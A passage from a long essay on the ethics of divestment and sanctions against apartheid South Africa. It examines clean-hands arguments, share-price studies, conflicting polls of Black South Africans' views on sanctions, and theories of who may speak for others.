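This view is less convincing about factories. A shareholder has usually never dealt with the workers, but an employer has hired them, and they have built their lives around the job. Under the pass laws, their right to live in the city also depended on it. Ó Laoghaire argues that a company already doing people significant good by operating in a country must consider how its decisions will affect them. This duty does not oblige the company to stay forever, but it supports COSATU's demand that departing companies give notice and negotiate.

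The defence also fails to cover the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. Congress forbade new investment in South Africa by Americans who wanted to make it, which required a justification that a single investor declining to invest did not need.

### If the victims ask investors to stay

Suppose the carmaker's Black workers hold a fair ballot and ask the fund in Michigan to keep its shares. If the trustee sells them to another fund anyway, the workers' wages stay the same. The shares belong to the fund, so she hasn't overruled the workers on anything that was theirs to decide. If she sells because she does not want the fund's pensioners to live on profits from apartheid, she has made no judgement about what is good for the workers, so the paternalism objection does not apply to her.

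A trustee who sells only to keep her fund from being complicit in apartheid is less open to the charge of paternalism than one who sells to help. But she can't then tell her pensioners that she sold for the sake of Black South Africans, who in this example have asked her not to sell.

The request matters more if leaving will put the workers out of a job. Pasternak and Stemplowska (2022), in *Are severe sanctions on Russia morally justified?*, imagine a customer who discovers that the owner of her corner shop invests his earnings in violent crime. They think she must stop shopping there if she can, even if someone in the shop loses a job. They consider the duty to stop contributing to grave harm more demanding than the duty to rescue, which may require a passer-by to sacrifice a phone, but perhaps not a career, to save a child from a dog. They conclude that even a serious risk of unemployment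 for ordinary Russians is no reason to go on trading with Russia.

In their example, the shop assistant is a bystander, but in South Africa the person who might lose her job was also a victim of the crime. Suppose the owner's money pays men who beat the assistant on her way home, and she begs customers to keep coming because she needs the wage. A customer who leaves no longer helps fund the beatings, but the assistant may lose her job and still be beaten, and it is hard to see how leaving respects her.

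Her request weakens the case for leaving, since it waives her own complaint against the customers. But a request for investment, like consent to sanctions, covers only the people who make it, and this includes the request that Buthelezi's rally sent to Western governments. Workers who asked a carmaker to stay could not speak for a family whom the police removed from their home in the carmaker's vans.

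The philosopher Shmuel Nili and Armstrong disagree about how much harm to victims an outsider's wish for clean hands can justify. Nili thinks that democracies should refuse to trade with dictatorships for the sake of their own integrity, unless refusing threatens survival on a massive scale. Armstrong replies that our integrity isn't worth a significant rise in torture or arbitrary imprisonment either, though he allows that victims might reasonably bear small burdens. Ó Laoghaire gives the example of a hungry country whose selfish leader will win re-election if foreigners send food. Sending it makes the foreigners complicit in what the leader does next, but letting people starve for that reason would be grotesque. Ó Laoghaire uses the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein's term "spattered hands" for such donors, who mean well and do some good but knowingly contribute to wrongs that others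 commit.

He thinks companies should consult the people a withdrawal affects, but not give them a veto. That seems about right for a plant closure. An employer that closed a plant without listening to workers who had asked it to stay would wrong them, even though they had no permanent right to their jobs.

### If the victims ask investors to leave

If the clean-hands argument is sound, some investors already had a duty to do what Tutu and the ANC asked of them. A request can still change that duty in several ways.

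An appeal removes excuses. Once COSATU had condemned sales to local managers as "corporate camouflage", a director could no longer say that he hadn't understood what such a sale would achieve. An appeal can also help an investor choose between selling at once, selling after a year's warning and giving away the dividends. And any people harmed by divestment who had appealed for it give up their complaint about that harm.

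Thomas Pogge has proposed that democracies write into their constitutions that no future dictator may sell the country's resources on the people's behalf. Armstrong, discussing the purchase of oil and minerals from dictators, thinks an explicit refusal like this would weigh more with foreign buyers than the mere absence of consent, though he would still let them consider the consequences. This suggests that a public appeal for withdrawal also weighs more than silence, but does not settle the matter if leaving would do great harm.

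The duty to keep clean hands also lasted longer than a warrant based on the ANC's appeals, which lapsed when Mandela asked in September 1993 for sanctions to end. An investor who had sold to avoid profiting from white rule could have waited to reinvest until the election seven months later, when most South Africans first had a vote. During those months, though, her refusal to invest would have harmed people who were publicly asking for investment.

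### What the boycott did to share prices

All this assumes that selling shares affects someone. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how markets responded to announcements of legislative pressure, shareholder pressure, and companies' own decisions to leave South Africa. If traders expected any of these to cost companies money, share prices should have fallen when the news came out.

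"The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets ..." (1999) found that pressure to divest had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. The paper attributes this to how little business the companies did there, and simple arithmetic supports that explanation. A company that earned 1 per cent of its profits in South Africa would lose roughly 1 per cent of its value if those profits vanished, and a share price can easily move that much in a day. News that raised the chance of withdrawal by 10 percentage points should have moved the price by only about 0.1 per cent.

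An effect of that size would be very hard for the study to detect even if it were real. Prices also respond only to surprises, and traders may have expected much of the pressure. Ivo Welch nevertheless went further in a lecture in Los Angeles, reported by the Daily Bruin (2014). He said that even the worldwide embargo "seemed to have zero effect economically", citing the lack of a statistically significant change in the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. But share prices are a poor guide to employment, and the International Monetary Fund paper attributed slower employment growth partly to financial sanctions.

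The result also doesn't cover every boycott. In *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, Luo and Balvers (2017) found that when some investors persistently refuse to hold "sin stocks", such as tobacco companies, other investors demand a higher return, which makes capital more expensive for those companies. The size of this premium varies with the share of wealth that socially responsible investors own. Most of the companies targeted over South Africa did only a small part of their business there. A boycott over a company's main product, by investors with a large share of the market's money, might well make its capital more expensive.

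Campaigners had a different mechanism in mind. A student at Welch's lecture, who wanted his university to sell its fossil fuel shares, replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one. In the South African case, campaigners hoped that bad publicity, hostile shareholder meetings and the loss of city contracts would make directors and bankers decide that the country was not worth the trouble. The 1999 study doesn't refute this. A company that earned almost nothing in South Africa gave up very little by leaving, so a fairly small nuisance might be enough to persuade it. The study also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares once it had left, which would have been a modest reward for leaving.

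It is much less clear how often the pressure decided the matter, because General Motors and the foreign banks also had to consider the township revolt and a weak economy.

### Harmless or effective

Divestment that changes nothing takes away no jobs, so it needs very little warrant, but it also does very little good. If divestment works by making companies leave South Africa, it may help to end apartheid, but some workers will lose their jobs and can ask who gave the investors permission.

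Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a company with 1,000 Black workers will leave by 20 percentage points. If leaving means closing the plant, an average of 200 jobs are lost because of the campaign. If the company sells to a local buyer who keeps 900 of the workers, the average loss is 20. A campaign with half the influence would lead to half as many job losses but also have half the effect on apartheid, so the trade-off would be the same. The trade-off depends on how companies leave. Selling to a local buyer saves jobs, but as COSATU complained, it may also leave the government no worse off.

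David Baldwin, a political scientist cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that sanctions that barely harm an economy can still influence a government that does not want to be a pariah. Divestment could have embarrassed white South Africans without costing any worker a wage. But an investor who relies on this argument needs some evidence that the embarrassment mattered, and she can't also take credit for factory closures, since those cost workers their wages.

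Without any appeal, then, an investor could sell shares to another buyer, decline to buy new ones, or refuse to lend to the South African state. Refusing to lend is the hardest of the three to defend, because a general end to lending did hurt job-seekers. But lending to the state contributed to apartheid directly enough that a lender could reasonably refuse, at least while ordinary people could still get food and medicine.

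A company that closed a factory needed a stronger warrant, as did a legislature that forbade others to invest. An organised campaign that sold shares to drive companies out needed one too, even though each sale by itself was harmless. An appeal could supply that warrant, and preventing a much greater harm might also do so, but the wish to avoid complicity was not enough on its own. Most of the divestment campaign aimed to drive companies out. Its supporters wanted General Motors to leave Port Elizabeth, so they owed the people who worked there a justification beyond the right to sell their own shares.

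## What Black South Africans told pollsters about sanctions

In May 1986 South Africa's Catholic bishops wrote that the opinion of the oppressed was the most important factor in deciding how much suffering economic pressure should be allowed to cause. Their statement, which is among the Reagan Library briefing papers, therefore called it imperative to canvass those views as fully as possible. Pollsters had already started, and both sides of the sanctions debate cited poll results. Pascoe wrote that in "poll after poll" significant majorities of Black South Africans had opposed sanctions. Bread for the World, an American Christian anti-hunger group, wrote that polls indicated overwhelming Black support. The group made support from the people it hoped to help a major condition for backing sanctions.

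Both sides could cite real surveys, because the answers changed a great deal with the question. Most respondents favoured economic pressure when interviewers offered it with conditions attached, but not when interviewers said Black workers would lose their jobs because of it.

### Samuel and Joseph

Opponents of sanctions most often cited a survey by Lawrence Schlemmer, a sociologist at the University of Natal. According to Time, the US State Department paid for it, when American policy was to keep companies in South Africa. Interviewers spoke to 451 Black production workers in Port Elizabeth and the Transvaal, the province containing Johannesburg and Pretoria, and a separate team spoke to 100 in Durban. Hansard (1985) dates the survey to May 1984, four months before the township revolt began.

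Schlemmer's *Overseas investment in SA*, extracted in the Black Sash magazine in February 1985, gives the exact wording of the question. Interviewers described two men. Samuel thinks people, banks and companies overseas must stop buying South African goods and stop sending money to build factories, "so as to frighten the South African government into getting rid of Apartheid". Joseph thinks they should go on doing both "because it makes jobs for all people in South Africa". Asked which man they agreed with, 25 per cent of the workers chose Samuel and 75 per cent chose Joseph. In Durban, 28 per cent chose Samuel.

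Critics could object that Joseph's mention of jobs tilted the question towards him. Schlemmer replied that Samuel's mention of ending apartheid tilted it just as much the other way. He had better evidence from another question in the interview, which mentioned neither jobs nor apartheid. Interviewers told workers that groups in America and England were trying to persuade banks and organisations not to put money into South African factories, and asked whether this was good or bad. The result was almost the same, with 26 per cent answering "good" and 74 per cent "bad". A similar question about trade sanctions produced the same split. Joseph's argument may have stayed in some workers' minds, but many clearly thought of jobs without prompting. Among those who answered "bad", 54 per cent gave fewer jobs as a reason, or about 40 per cent of the whole sample.

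Not all of those who answered "good" hoped the companies would leave. Their most common reason was that the campaign would encourage better wages and conditions (39 per cent), ahead of political rights (28 per cent). These workers seem to have valued the campaign as a threat that would make employers behave better, much as some union organisers did.

Interviewers also offered three policies for American companies and read them out twice, reversing the order the second time:

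- 59 per cent wanted the companies to build as many factories as they could, making as many jobs for Blacks as they could.
- 32 per cent wanted them to run factories only if they could pay high wages, give good pensions and help with housing, "even if they make fewer jobs".
- 9 per cent wanted them not to run factories in South Africa at all, because they made the government stronger.

Schlemmer concluded from the 9 per cent that total disinvestment by American companies had virtually no support among these workers. That is a fair reading of the figure, but the new option drew 16 points from each side. Samuel's support fell from 25 per cent to 9, and Joseph's from 75 per cent to 59. About a fifth of the people who had sided with Joseph apparently did not want foreign investment unconditionally, and had chosen him because the only alternative was a boycott. The comparison is rough, because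 the second question was only about American companies and no longer gave the end of apartheid as the reason for leaving.

The results varied little between groups. Trade union members were no more likely than other workers to side with Samuel, and 13 per cent of union members wanted American companies out. Support for Samuel was 33 per cent among workers aged 16 to 24 and 20 per cent among those aged 35 and over. Schlemmer also reported figures for employees of American companies, but his sample included only 55 of them, so chance could move a result by about 12 points either way.

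Alec Erwin of FOSATU, the union federation that preceded COSATU, complained in 1985 that the survey basically asked workers whether they would lose their jobs to show support for disinvestment. The published questions did not include that one. But Erwin was right that the choice between Samuel and Joseph was too simple. FOSATU wanted campaigners abroad to keep up the pressure on investors, but it also wanted the factories to stay, since its members had built them up. Workers who agreed with FOSATU could not express that position by choosing either man.

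Schlemmer thought the workers were neither apathetic nor ignorant, so their preferences should count. Over a third said they would join a mass political strike, and many supported the organisations campaigning abroad for disinvestment. They still wanted to protect their jobs. He concluded that disinvestment, whatever its merits as a way of fighting white interests, could not be presented as a campaign on behalf of the Black rank and file. Campaigners could still argue that it would benefit these workers whether or not they wanted it, but they would have to give up their usual reply to the paternalism objection, that Black South Africans had made the decision for themselves.

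### Half in the middle

Supporters of sanctions preferred a survey that Mark Orkin, a director of the South African research group Community Agency for Social Enquiry, ran in 1985, only in cities. He published it as a joint study with the Institute for Black Research in Durban, titled *Disinvestment, the struggle, and the future: what black South Africans really think* (Orkin, 1986). According to Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987), about a quarter of respondents wanted full disinvestment, half wanted it on conditions, and a quarter opposed it.

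A quarter of Orkin's respondents chose full disinvestment, much like the 25 per cent of Schlemmer's who chose Samuel, but Orkin's result means more because those respondents could have chosen a milder option. Schlemmer's three-option question is the fairer comparison, and on that question only 9 per cent chose complete withdrawal. The two surveys disagree even more about investment without conditions, which had the support of 59 per cent of Schlemmer's workers and only about a quarter of Orkin's respondents. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that size, since it would move a result from 451 interviews by only about 4 points either way.

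Some of the gap may be a real change of opinion. By late 1985 the township revolt was a year old. Schlemmer had also interviewed only people with factory jobs, while Orkin interviewed city residents in general, many of whom had no factory job to lose.

The conditional position was older than either survey. In March 1977 the American ambassador, William Bowdler, sent Washington a confidential cable on Black attitudes to foreign investment. The Southern Africa Committee (1978), a New York group, received a leaked copy and published it in full. Bowdler had the impression that Blacks who thought about the issue were roughly divided between those who wanted disinvestment and those who wanted investment to stay only where it helped Blacks directly and soon. He thought a smaller group wanted investment on any basis. He had no poll and stressed that few people held well-defined opinions. But his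 cable makes it unlikely that Orkin created the middle group simply by offering it as an option.

People in this group are hard to count as for or against disinvestment. Someone who wants a company to leave unless it meets certain conditions also wants it to stay if it meets them. "Conditional disinvestment" and "conditional investment" can therefore describe the same opinion, and a researcher's choice of label can add half the population to either side.

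### Why both sides quoted 73 per cent

This probably explains why 73 per cent was reported both as support for disinvestment and as opposition to it. *What will Kennedy say now?*, an article in Inkatha's magazine *Clarion Call*, reports Orkin's claim that 73 per cent of Blacks in metropolitan areas favoured some form of disinvestment. On 6 June 1986, a commentator on South African radio told listeners abroad that more than 73 per cent of Black people would not support disinvestment or sanctions if these led to greater hardship among Blacks. He attributed the figure to the Institute for Black Research and called it an embarrassment for the Institute's head, Fatima Meer, who was active in the UDF and had criticised Schlemmer's survey.

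Both figures may well come from the same survey, since the Institute was Orkin's partner in the 1985 study, though this is an inference. If they do, each side could reach about three-quarters of the sample by including the half who wanted disinvestment on conditions. One side could count them with the supporters of full disinvestment, as people who favoured some form of disinvestment, and the other could count them with the opponents, as people who did not want full disinvestment.

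The commentator's condition about hardship is harder to explain. When Orkin asked about job losses in 1987, the newspaper described the question as new, so the 1985 questionnaire presumably did not include it. Either the commentator added the condition himself, or the Institute had asked about hardship in a separate survey. The Reagan Library's copy shows that State Department officials put the commentary in a briefing pack for a White House event in July 1986. They kept the condition in their summary but left it out of the heading, where they wrote that Blacks did not favour sanctions.

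Other figures from the same period are also hard to reconcile. The commentator cited a finding by the Human Sciences Research Council, a state-funded body, that 68 per cent of Black people opposed any form of sanctions. *Sanctions Now!* (Bnengu 1986), a paper for a YMCA conference in Zimbabwe, cited a *Sunday Times* poll in which 77 per cent supported boycotts and sanctions. Neither gave the wording of the question, without which the figures are almost useless.

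People sometimes quoted a survey as evidence on a question it had not included. Clarion Call's *Surveys canvass Black opinion* lists another Human Sciences Research Council survey, of 1,500 Black adults in and around Johannesburg and Pretoria, as evidence that an overwhelming majority opposed disinvestment. But the result it reports is about who would suffer most from disinvestment: over 60 per cent thought Blacks would, while 14 per cent thought whites would. Biko made much the same forecast while supporting pressure on investment.

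### From 67 per cent to 40

In August and September 1987, Orkin's agency surveyed 800 Black South Africans across the country, this time including rural areas. Respondents chose between three positions on sanctions, and then said whether they would still support sanctions if Black people lost their jobs as a result.

On the first question, 46 per cent wanted sanctions until the government lifted the state of emergency, freed political prisoners, legalised banned organisations and abandoned apartheid. Another 21 per cent wanted sanctions without conditions until the government surrendered power, and 26 per cent opposed sanctions. The remaining 7 per cent were presumably undecided. On the second question, 14 per cent would support sanctions regardless of unemployment, 26 per cent would accept some job losses but not many, and 60 per cent would accept no job losses.

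| | Share of sample | People, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sanctions (46% + 21%) | 67% | 536 |
| Would accept at least some Black job losses (26% + 14%) | 40% | 320 |
| Difference | 27 points | 216 |

Even if the 60 per cent who would accept no job losses included everyone who opposed sanctions (26 per cent) or was undecided (7 per cent), the other 27 per cent of the sample must have been supporters. At least two in every five supporters therefore wanted sanctions only if no Black worker lost a job. Some of the firmest supporters also had reservations about job losses, since 21 per cent wanted sanctions without political conditions but only 14 per cent wanted them however many jobs were lost.

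The newspaper reported that two-thirds of Black South Africans supported sanctions. The following year, the Los Angeles Times article on Black jobs used the same survey as evidence that most Blacks opposed sanctions if they would lead to job losses. Both reports were accurate, except that the article gave the figure as "more than 60%" when it was 60 per cent. But the two-thirds figure is a poor guide to whether Black South Africans accepted the job losses, because almost any sanctions would have led to some.

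Orkin thought the answers helped to explain why unions and churches wanted comprehensive, mandatory sanctions, which they hoped would have the greatest political effect while keeping the unavoidable hardship as short as possible. That was COSATU's reasoning, but Orkin's respondents had not endorsed it, since 60 per cent of them would not accept even a short period of job losses.

In 1988 the Investor Responsibility Research Center, an independent research group in Washington whose work had helped the American divestment campaign, reviewed the polls and conducted its own interviews. *What will Kennedy say now?* quotes its conclusion that most Africans did not favour sanctions or the withdrawal of foreign companies "if those measures will also increase black unemployment". The Center estimated that 14 to 26 per cent supported sanctions whatever the consequences. It said that many more might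 support them if they believed Black unemployment would not rise, and that many doubted sanctions would help to end apartheid at all.

The Los Angeles Times article quotes a stronger claim from the Center's review, that when respondents weighed the political goals of sanctions against possible unemployment, "no more than 26% in any poll expressed support for sanctions". This can be true only if "support" means support however many jobs are lost, because the Center's review included Orkin's survey, in which 40 per cent of respondents would accept at least some job losses.

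The same article reports John Kane-Berman of the South African Institute of Race Relations as saying that Black support for sanctions had shrunk from one in four to one in seven in two years. His figures match the quarter who supported full disinvestment in Orkin's 1985 survey and the 14 per cent who would accept any number of job losses in 1987. If these were his sources, he was comparing answers to two different questions. On the more similar questions, hard-line support in the cities rose from about a quarter to 29 per cent.

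### Botha's name in the question

Orkin's interviewers told respondents who supported each position. They said the case against sanctions had the support of President P. W. Botha and his government, the white liberal opposition, businessmen like Harry Oppenheimer, and "homeland leaders like Chief Buthelezi".

Schlemmer told the *Weekly Mail* (later the *Mail & Guardian*) that this mixed a question about sanctions with a question about leaders. A respondent had to side with Botha to reject sanctions. "I am surprised that as many as 26 percent of people oppose sanctions," he said. Orkin replied that it was important to give the political tendencies associated with each position as background, as he had done in 1985.

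The survey also asked which leaders and parties people supported, which helps show how much the names could have mattered. The ANC had the support of 24 per cent, the UDF 7 per cent and Tutu 6 per cent, or 37 per cent together. Since 67 per cent supported sanctions, at least 30 per cent of the sample did so without choosing any of these three. Loyalty to the best-known advocates of sanctions therefore explains only part of the result. Dislike of Botha could explain more. Only 10 per cent supported the government and 11 per cent Inkatha, together not much less than the 26 per cent who opposed sanctions.

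Schlemmer was probably right that the names raised support for sanctions, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much. Orkin could have measured the effect by reading the names to only a random half of the sample, but his reply to Schlemmer mentioned no such test. The names may also have inflated the 40 per cent, since someone who had just sided against Botha might not have wanted to back down when asked about job losses.

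Orkin's method still had some merit. Because the case for sanctions was censored, many respondents would have judged the policy partly by who was behind it, as voters do everywhere. Whether a poll question should include the names depends on its purpose. A foreigner who wants to know whether workers accept losing their wages should leave the names out, because she needs the workers' own view of the loss, but she has to mention the ANC if she wants to know whether people would follow its decision on sanctions.

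### The countryside and the fear of answering

Schlemmer's survey and Orkin's first one left out most of the country. In 1987, 59 per cent of Orkin's respondents lived in rural areas, 14 per cent in small towns and 27 per cent in metropolitan areas. The newspaper gives separate results only for the metropolitan areas, where 81 per cent supported sanctions and 14 per cent opposed them. If the national figures reflect each area's share of respondents, support outside the metropolitan areas must have been about 62 per cent and opposition about 30 per cent.

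Rural respondents were less enthusiastic about sanctions, though most still supported them when pollsters did not mention jobs. Their answers matter a great deal in judging whether Black South Africans consented to sanctions, because rural respondents included farm workers, whom import bans threatened directly, and families who lived on money sent from the cities. The newspaper does not report how many rural respondents would have accepted job losses.

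Because the law made it dangerous to advocate sanctions, some people may have hidden their support. According to Hansard, Malcolm Rifkind, a British minister, told Parliament in April 1985 that figures from such polls should be treated with caution "in the circumstances prevailing in South Africa", though he thought Schlemmer's general conclusion was valid. The Investor Responsibility Research Center gave fear little weight, arguing that the state cared more about silencing public figures than ordinary people. But respondents had no way of knowing that, so fear may still have affected their answers.

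The surveys themselves contain better evidence about whether fear shaped the answers. Schlemmer's workers told interviewers that they supported banned organisations and would join a political strike. Admitting either was at least as dangerous as agreeing with Samuel, so fear of the police can hardly be the main reason three-quarters of them chose Joseph. In 1987, under a state of emergency, two-thirds of Orkin's respondents said openly that they supported sanctions. Fear could also have pushed answers towards support for sanctions, since activists had threatened or attacked some Blacks they regarded as collaborators, and a respondent might not know who had sent the interviewer.

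### Miners and the polls of 1989

Coal miners had more reason than most to worry about losing their jobs. The 1986 American law had banned South African coal, and *The Catholic Position*, another *Clarion Call* article, reports an estimate by a commission appointed by the Catholic bishops that ending all coal exports would put about 25,000 miners out of work, with some 100,000 people depending on their wages. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that 70 per cent of Black coal miners surveyed by the Deutsche Afrika Stiftung, a West German foundation, rejected sanctions. The article does not give the survey question, but the result fits the general pattern that people were less willing to accept losses that might be their own.

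Two polls in 1989 found that most Black respondents opposed sanctions. Oltmans reports both polls but does not give the wording of their questions. Early that year, a poll by the British newspaper *The Independent* and the broadcaster ITN found that 57.7 per cent of Black respondents opposed sanctions in any form and 37 per cent supported a boycott. In May, Gallup interviewed more than 2,000 South Africans, about 1,600 of them Black, for the Chamber of Mines, which represented the mining companies. Among the Black respondents, 82 per cent opposed sanctions and 85 per cent opposed disinvestment.

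The Chamber's members stood to lose a lot from sanctions, though this does not prove Gallup's figures wrong. But no more than 18 per cent can have supported sanctions in the second poll, about half the share in the first poll a few months earlier. Opinion is unlikely to have changed so much so quickly, so the difference probably came mostly from the questions or the sample. Eugene Nyati, whom Oltmans quotes, warned that polls about South Africa's vulnerability to sanctions meant little if the questions were simplistic or biased, or if respondents did not understand the subject.

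| Survey | Black respondents | Choice they faced | Support for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlemmer, 1984 | 451 factory workers, Transvaal and Port Elizabeth | Boycott to end apartheid, or trade and investment for jobs | 25% |
| Schlemmer, 1984 | The same workers | Three policies for American companies | 9% for withdrawal, 32% for good terms or none |
| Orkin, 1985 | City residents | Three positions, with supporters named | About a quarter full, half conditional |
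| Orkin, 1987 | 800 nationwide | Three positions, with supporters named | 21% unconditional, 46% conditional |
| Orkin, 1987 | The same people | Sanctions that cost Black jobs | 14% at any cost, 26% if few jobs |
| Independent and ITN, 1989 | Number not given by Oltmans | Wording not given by Oltmans | 37% |
| Gallup for the Chamber of Mines, 1989 | About 1,600 | Wording not given by Oltmans | 18% at most |

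The bishops' commission had also found that Black opinion seemed to "swing like a pendulum" depending on the survey, the question and who reported the answer. It thought that Black people desperately wanted an end to apartheid and would endure some hardship for it, but that only a minority would accept job losses.

### What the answers could justify

The unnamed Christian who wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* in August 1988 said most people in South Africa wanted sanctions and accepted the hardship. Orkin's 1987 survey supports the first claim but contradicts the second. Tambo's demand for immediate and total isolation had even fewer supporters. Only 21 per cent wanted sanctions without conditions, and 14 per cent wanted them whatever happened to jobs. COSATU's more guarded 1987 resolutions came much closer to what people told interviewers.

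The surveys are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Black South Africans as a whole had consented to losing jobs. Even the 40 per cent in Orkin's survey probably overstates how many had. His question was about job losses among Blacks in general, and a teacher or a pensioner could accept that some miners would lose their jobs without giving up anything. "Would you accept losing your own job?" would have been a better test of consent, but none of the published questions was worded that way. Even if 40 per cent had said yes to that question, they could not have consented on behalf of the other 60 per cent.

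Answering a poll also doesn't count as consent. A worker who agrees with Samuel is telling an interviewer what he thinks other people should do. He has not authorised a university in California to do anything, and he may reasonably expect his answer to be reported only as part of a percentage. He can't withdraw it later if his factory closes. A union ballot differs in all these respects, because the members know that the result will have consequences and can vote again.

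Opponents of sanctions also claimed more than the polls could support. As the newspaper describes the question, Orkin asked about job losses without promising anything in return, so the 60 per cent who would accept none were weighing a definite loss against an uncertain benefit. Tambo and COSATU, however, were proposing severe hardship for a short time in exchange for an early end to apartheid. To find out whether people would accept that, an interviewer could have asked them to choose between losing one job in ten for two years, followed by majority rule, and keeping those jobs under ten more years of apartheid. Some of the 60 per cent may have been willing to make the sacrifice but doubted that it would work, as the Investor Responsibility Research Center found that many did. Those doubts deserve attention, but respondents knew far more about what losing a wage would mean than about whether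 sanctions would succeed.

The group in the surveys that matters most to an investor is the 27 per cent who supported sanctions but would not accept any loss of Black jobs. Together with the 40 per cent who supported sanctions even if Black jobs were lost, they made up a clear majority for pressure that spared Black workers. A pension fund could apply something close to that pressure by refusing to lend to the police, or by selling shares without demanding that any factory close. The surveys give much less support to a campaign for General Motors to shut its plant, unless the campaign could show that the workers would keep their jobs under a new owner.

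## Whose appeal counts when speakers are unelected or disagree

An opinion poll can show an investor what people think, but it is not a request to act. People such as Tutu and Tambo asked for sanctions, and people such as Buthelezi asked for investment, but no national electorate had chosen any of them. Tutu told a press conference in Johannesburg in 1986, "When I speak, I speak as Desmond Tutu," according to South African History Online. Foreigners still treated him as a voice of Black South Africa, and anyone who relied on him needed a reason to think that he could speak for others.

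### Speaking for people who have not chosen you

*The Representative Claim* (Saward 2006) treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others accept or dispute, rather than a fact created by an election. A maker presents to an audience a subject (the supposed representative) who stands for an object (a picture of the people represented). That picture is related to a referent, the actual people. When Biko said that "we blacks" were willing to suffer the consequences of lost investment, he was both maker and subject. The object was a people hardened by suffering and ready for more, while the referent was millions of individuals with different jobs and opinions.

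Tutu and Buthelezi gave different pictures of the same population. Tutu described people who would accept more hardship to be free, while Buthelezi described breadwinners who needed work. Saward thinks every such picture is selective, so nobody can be fully representative. The people described can always "read back" a speaker's claim about them, asking who the speaker is to tell them what they want. Black workers did this to Tutu when they met him with placards on his return from the United States. But a speaker can also silence people by appropriating their voice, especially if the speaker has platforms that they lack. South African law made this worse, since a worker who publicly contradicted Buthelezi risked prison.

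Saward's 2006 article describes how claims to represent others work but leaves open which ones should be believed. He has since argued, in the abstract of *Making Representations*, that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. By that standard, applause from an audience in Washington doesn't show that people in Soweto accept a speaker's claim to represent them.

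The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls someone an *informal representative* if an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group, although no systematic procedure elected or selected them. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* introduces her 2024 book on the subject, *Speaking for Others*. Her earlier article *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2021) uses the example of Booker T. Washington, the Black American educator who addressed a mixed audience in Atlanta in 1895. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced him as a representative of his race. Washington told the audience that the wisest Black Americans thought it folly to agitate for social equality, and he pledged their patient help to white Southerners. His critic W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white people were all too willing to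 take this as all that Black Americans wanted, but even he acknowledged that the country recognised Washington as the spokesman of ten million people.

Because the audience creates the role of representative, nobody can take it up alone, and a speaker may be unable to refuse it. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin (2021) points out that people often become representatives over their own protests or without knowing it. Tutu's disclaimer was honest about his mandate, but it could not end his role while foreigners kept quoting him. In 1988 Inkatha's magazine, which was hostile to him, complained that his personal views had extraordinary credibility abroad, as if he had considerable backing (South African History Online).

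Salkin thinks this power brings duties. Informal representatives should consult the people they speak for, welcome their criticism, tell them what they are doing and why, and train possible rivals so that the group does not depend on one person. She asks for their best efforts, because many groups are too large or scattered to consult in full. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, organisers could not question some 40,000 Black passengers one by one, so they consulted leaders from different parts of the community, and Martin Luther King drove around the city to see how many people were staying off the buses. He negotiated privately with the city and the bus company but later published the details, so the boycotters could object to what he had said in their name.

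The absence of complaints may be some evidence of support, but Salkin warns that support is hard to tell from fear among oppressed people. She also warns that spokesmen tend to be better off than the people they speak for. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker criticised King's colleagues for campaigning about public accommodations while ignoring sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare.

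Representatives must also advance the group's cause, which can conflict with their duty to consult the group. Salkin would normally give priority to the duties a representative owes directly to the group, so Tutu could not excuse a failure to consult just by saying that sanctions would work.

### Who elected Oxfam?

In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro argues that forms of authorisation and accountability can exist without elections, and that we should judge "self-appointed representatives" by them. *The Economist* had asked the title's question in 2000, when the British charity was helping to design debt relief for poor countries, and assumed that the answer, "nobody", settled the matter. Montanaro disagrees because elections are imprecise, leave some groups out and stop at national borders, so self-appointed representatives may reach people whom no elected politician serves.

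One of her examples is the musician Bono, who claimed to represent Africans in meetings with leaders of rich countries, though he lived far from Africa and in very different circumstances. She asks whether, if he helped persuade those leaders to double their aid to Africa, that should outweigh his distance from the people he claimed to represent. The question is harder for sanctions, because they can put the people they are meant to help out of work, which aid seldom does. A self-appointed spokesman therefore needs more authority to call for sanctions than to ask for aid.

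The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein thinks the argument over who counts as a representative is mostly a distraction. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) discusses Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law. The section requires companies to show that minerals in their products did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two Western campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write it. Academics and activists, some of them Congolese, predicted that mining companies would move elsewhere and leave tens of thousands of miners without work. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, though ENOUGH disputed it.

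If someone accused these groups of representing the miners badly, they could reply that they had never claimed to represent them and were only giving expert advice on an American law. Rubenstein therefore asks whether they misused their power. Campaigners do this if they seriously harm poor people's basic interests or push aside others who could have spoken for those people better. By her account, ENOUGH and Global Witness had influenced who spoke at an official hearing on the law, and Congolese critics went mostly unheard. That would have been wrong even if the law had turned out well. She also objects to campaigners cultivating the power to interfere in people's lives without having to consider their wishes, whether or not they use that power. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader, said that local groups were not very happy with the two organisations but were ready to work with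 them because they were so influential.

In 1987 COSATU complained that organised workers in South Africa had not controlled the sanctions campaigns. A London campaign that quoted Tutu but never asked the unions how companies should leave would have displaced the unions, even if it never claimed to speak for anyone.

Montanaro wants to treat such campaigners as representatives, because otherwise their obligations might be to the donors who fund them. Rubenstein disagrees and thinks outsiders should often step back to make room for better representatives. Her approach suits foreign campaigners and investors, who had power over South Africans but no claim to speak for them. It fits Tutu less well, because he did say what Black South Africans were prepared to endure, and the people he described could fairly ask how he knew.

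### Five tests for an appeal

These theories, and the four ways in which an appeal might justify outside pressure, suggest five questions to ask of any speaker.

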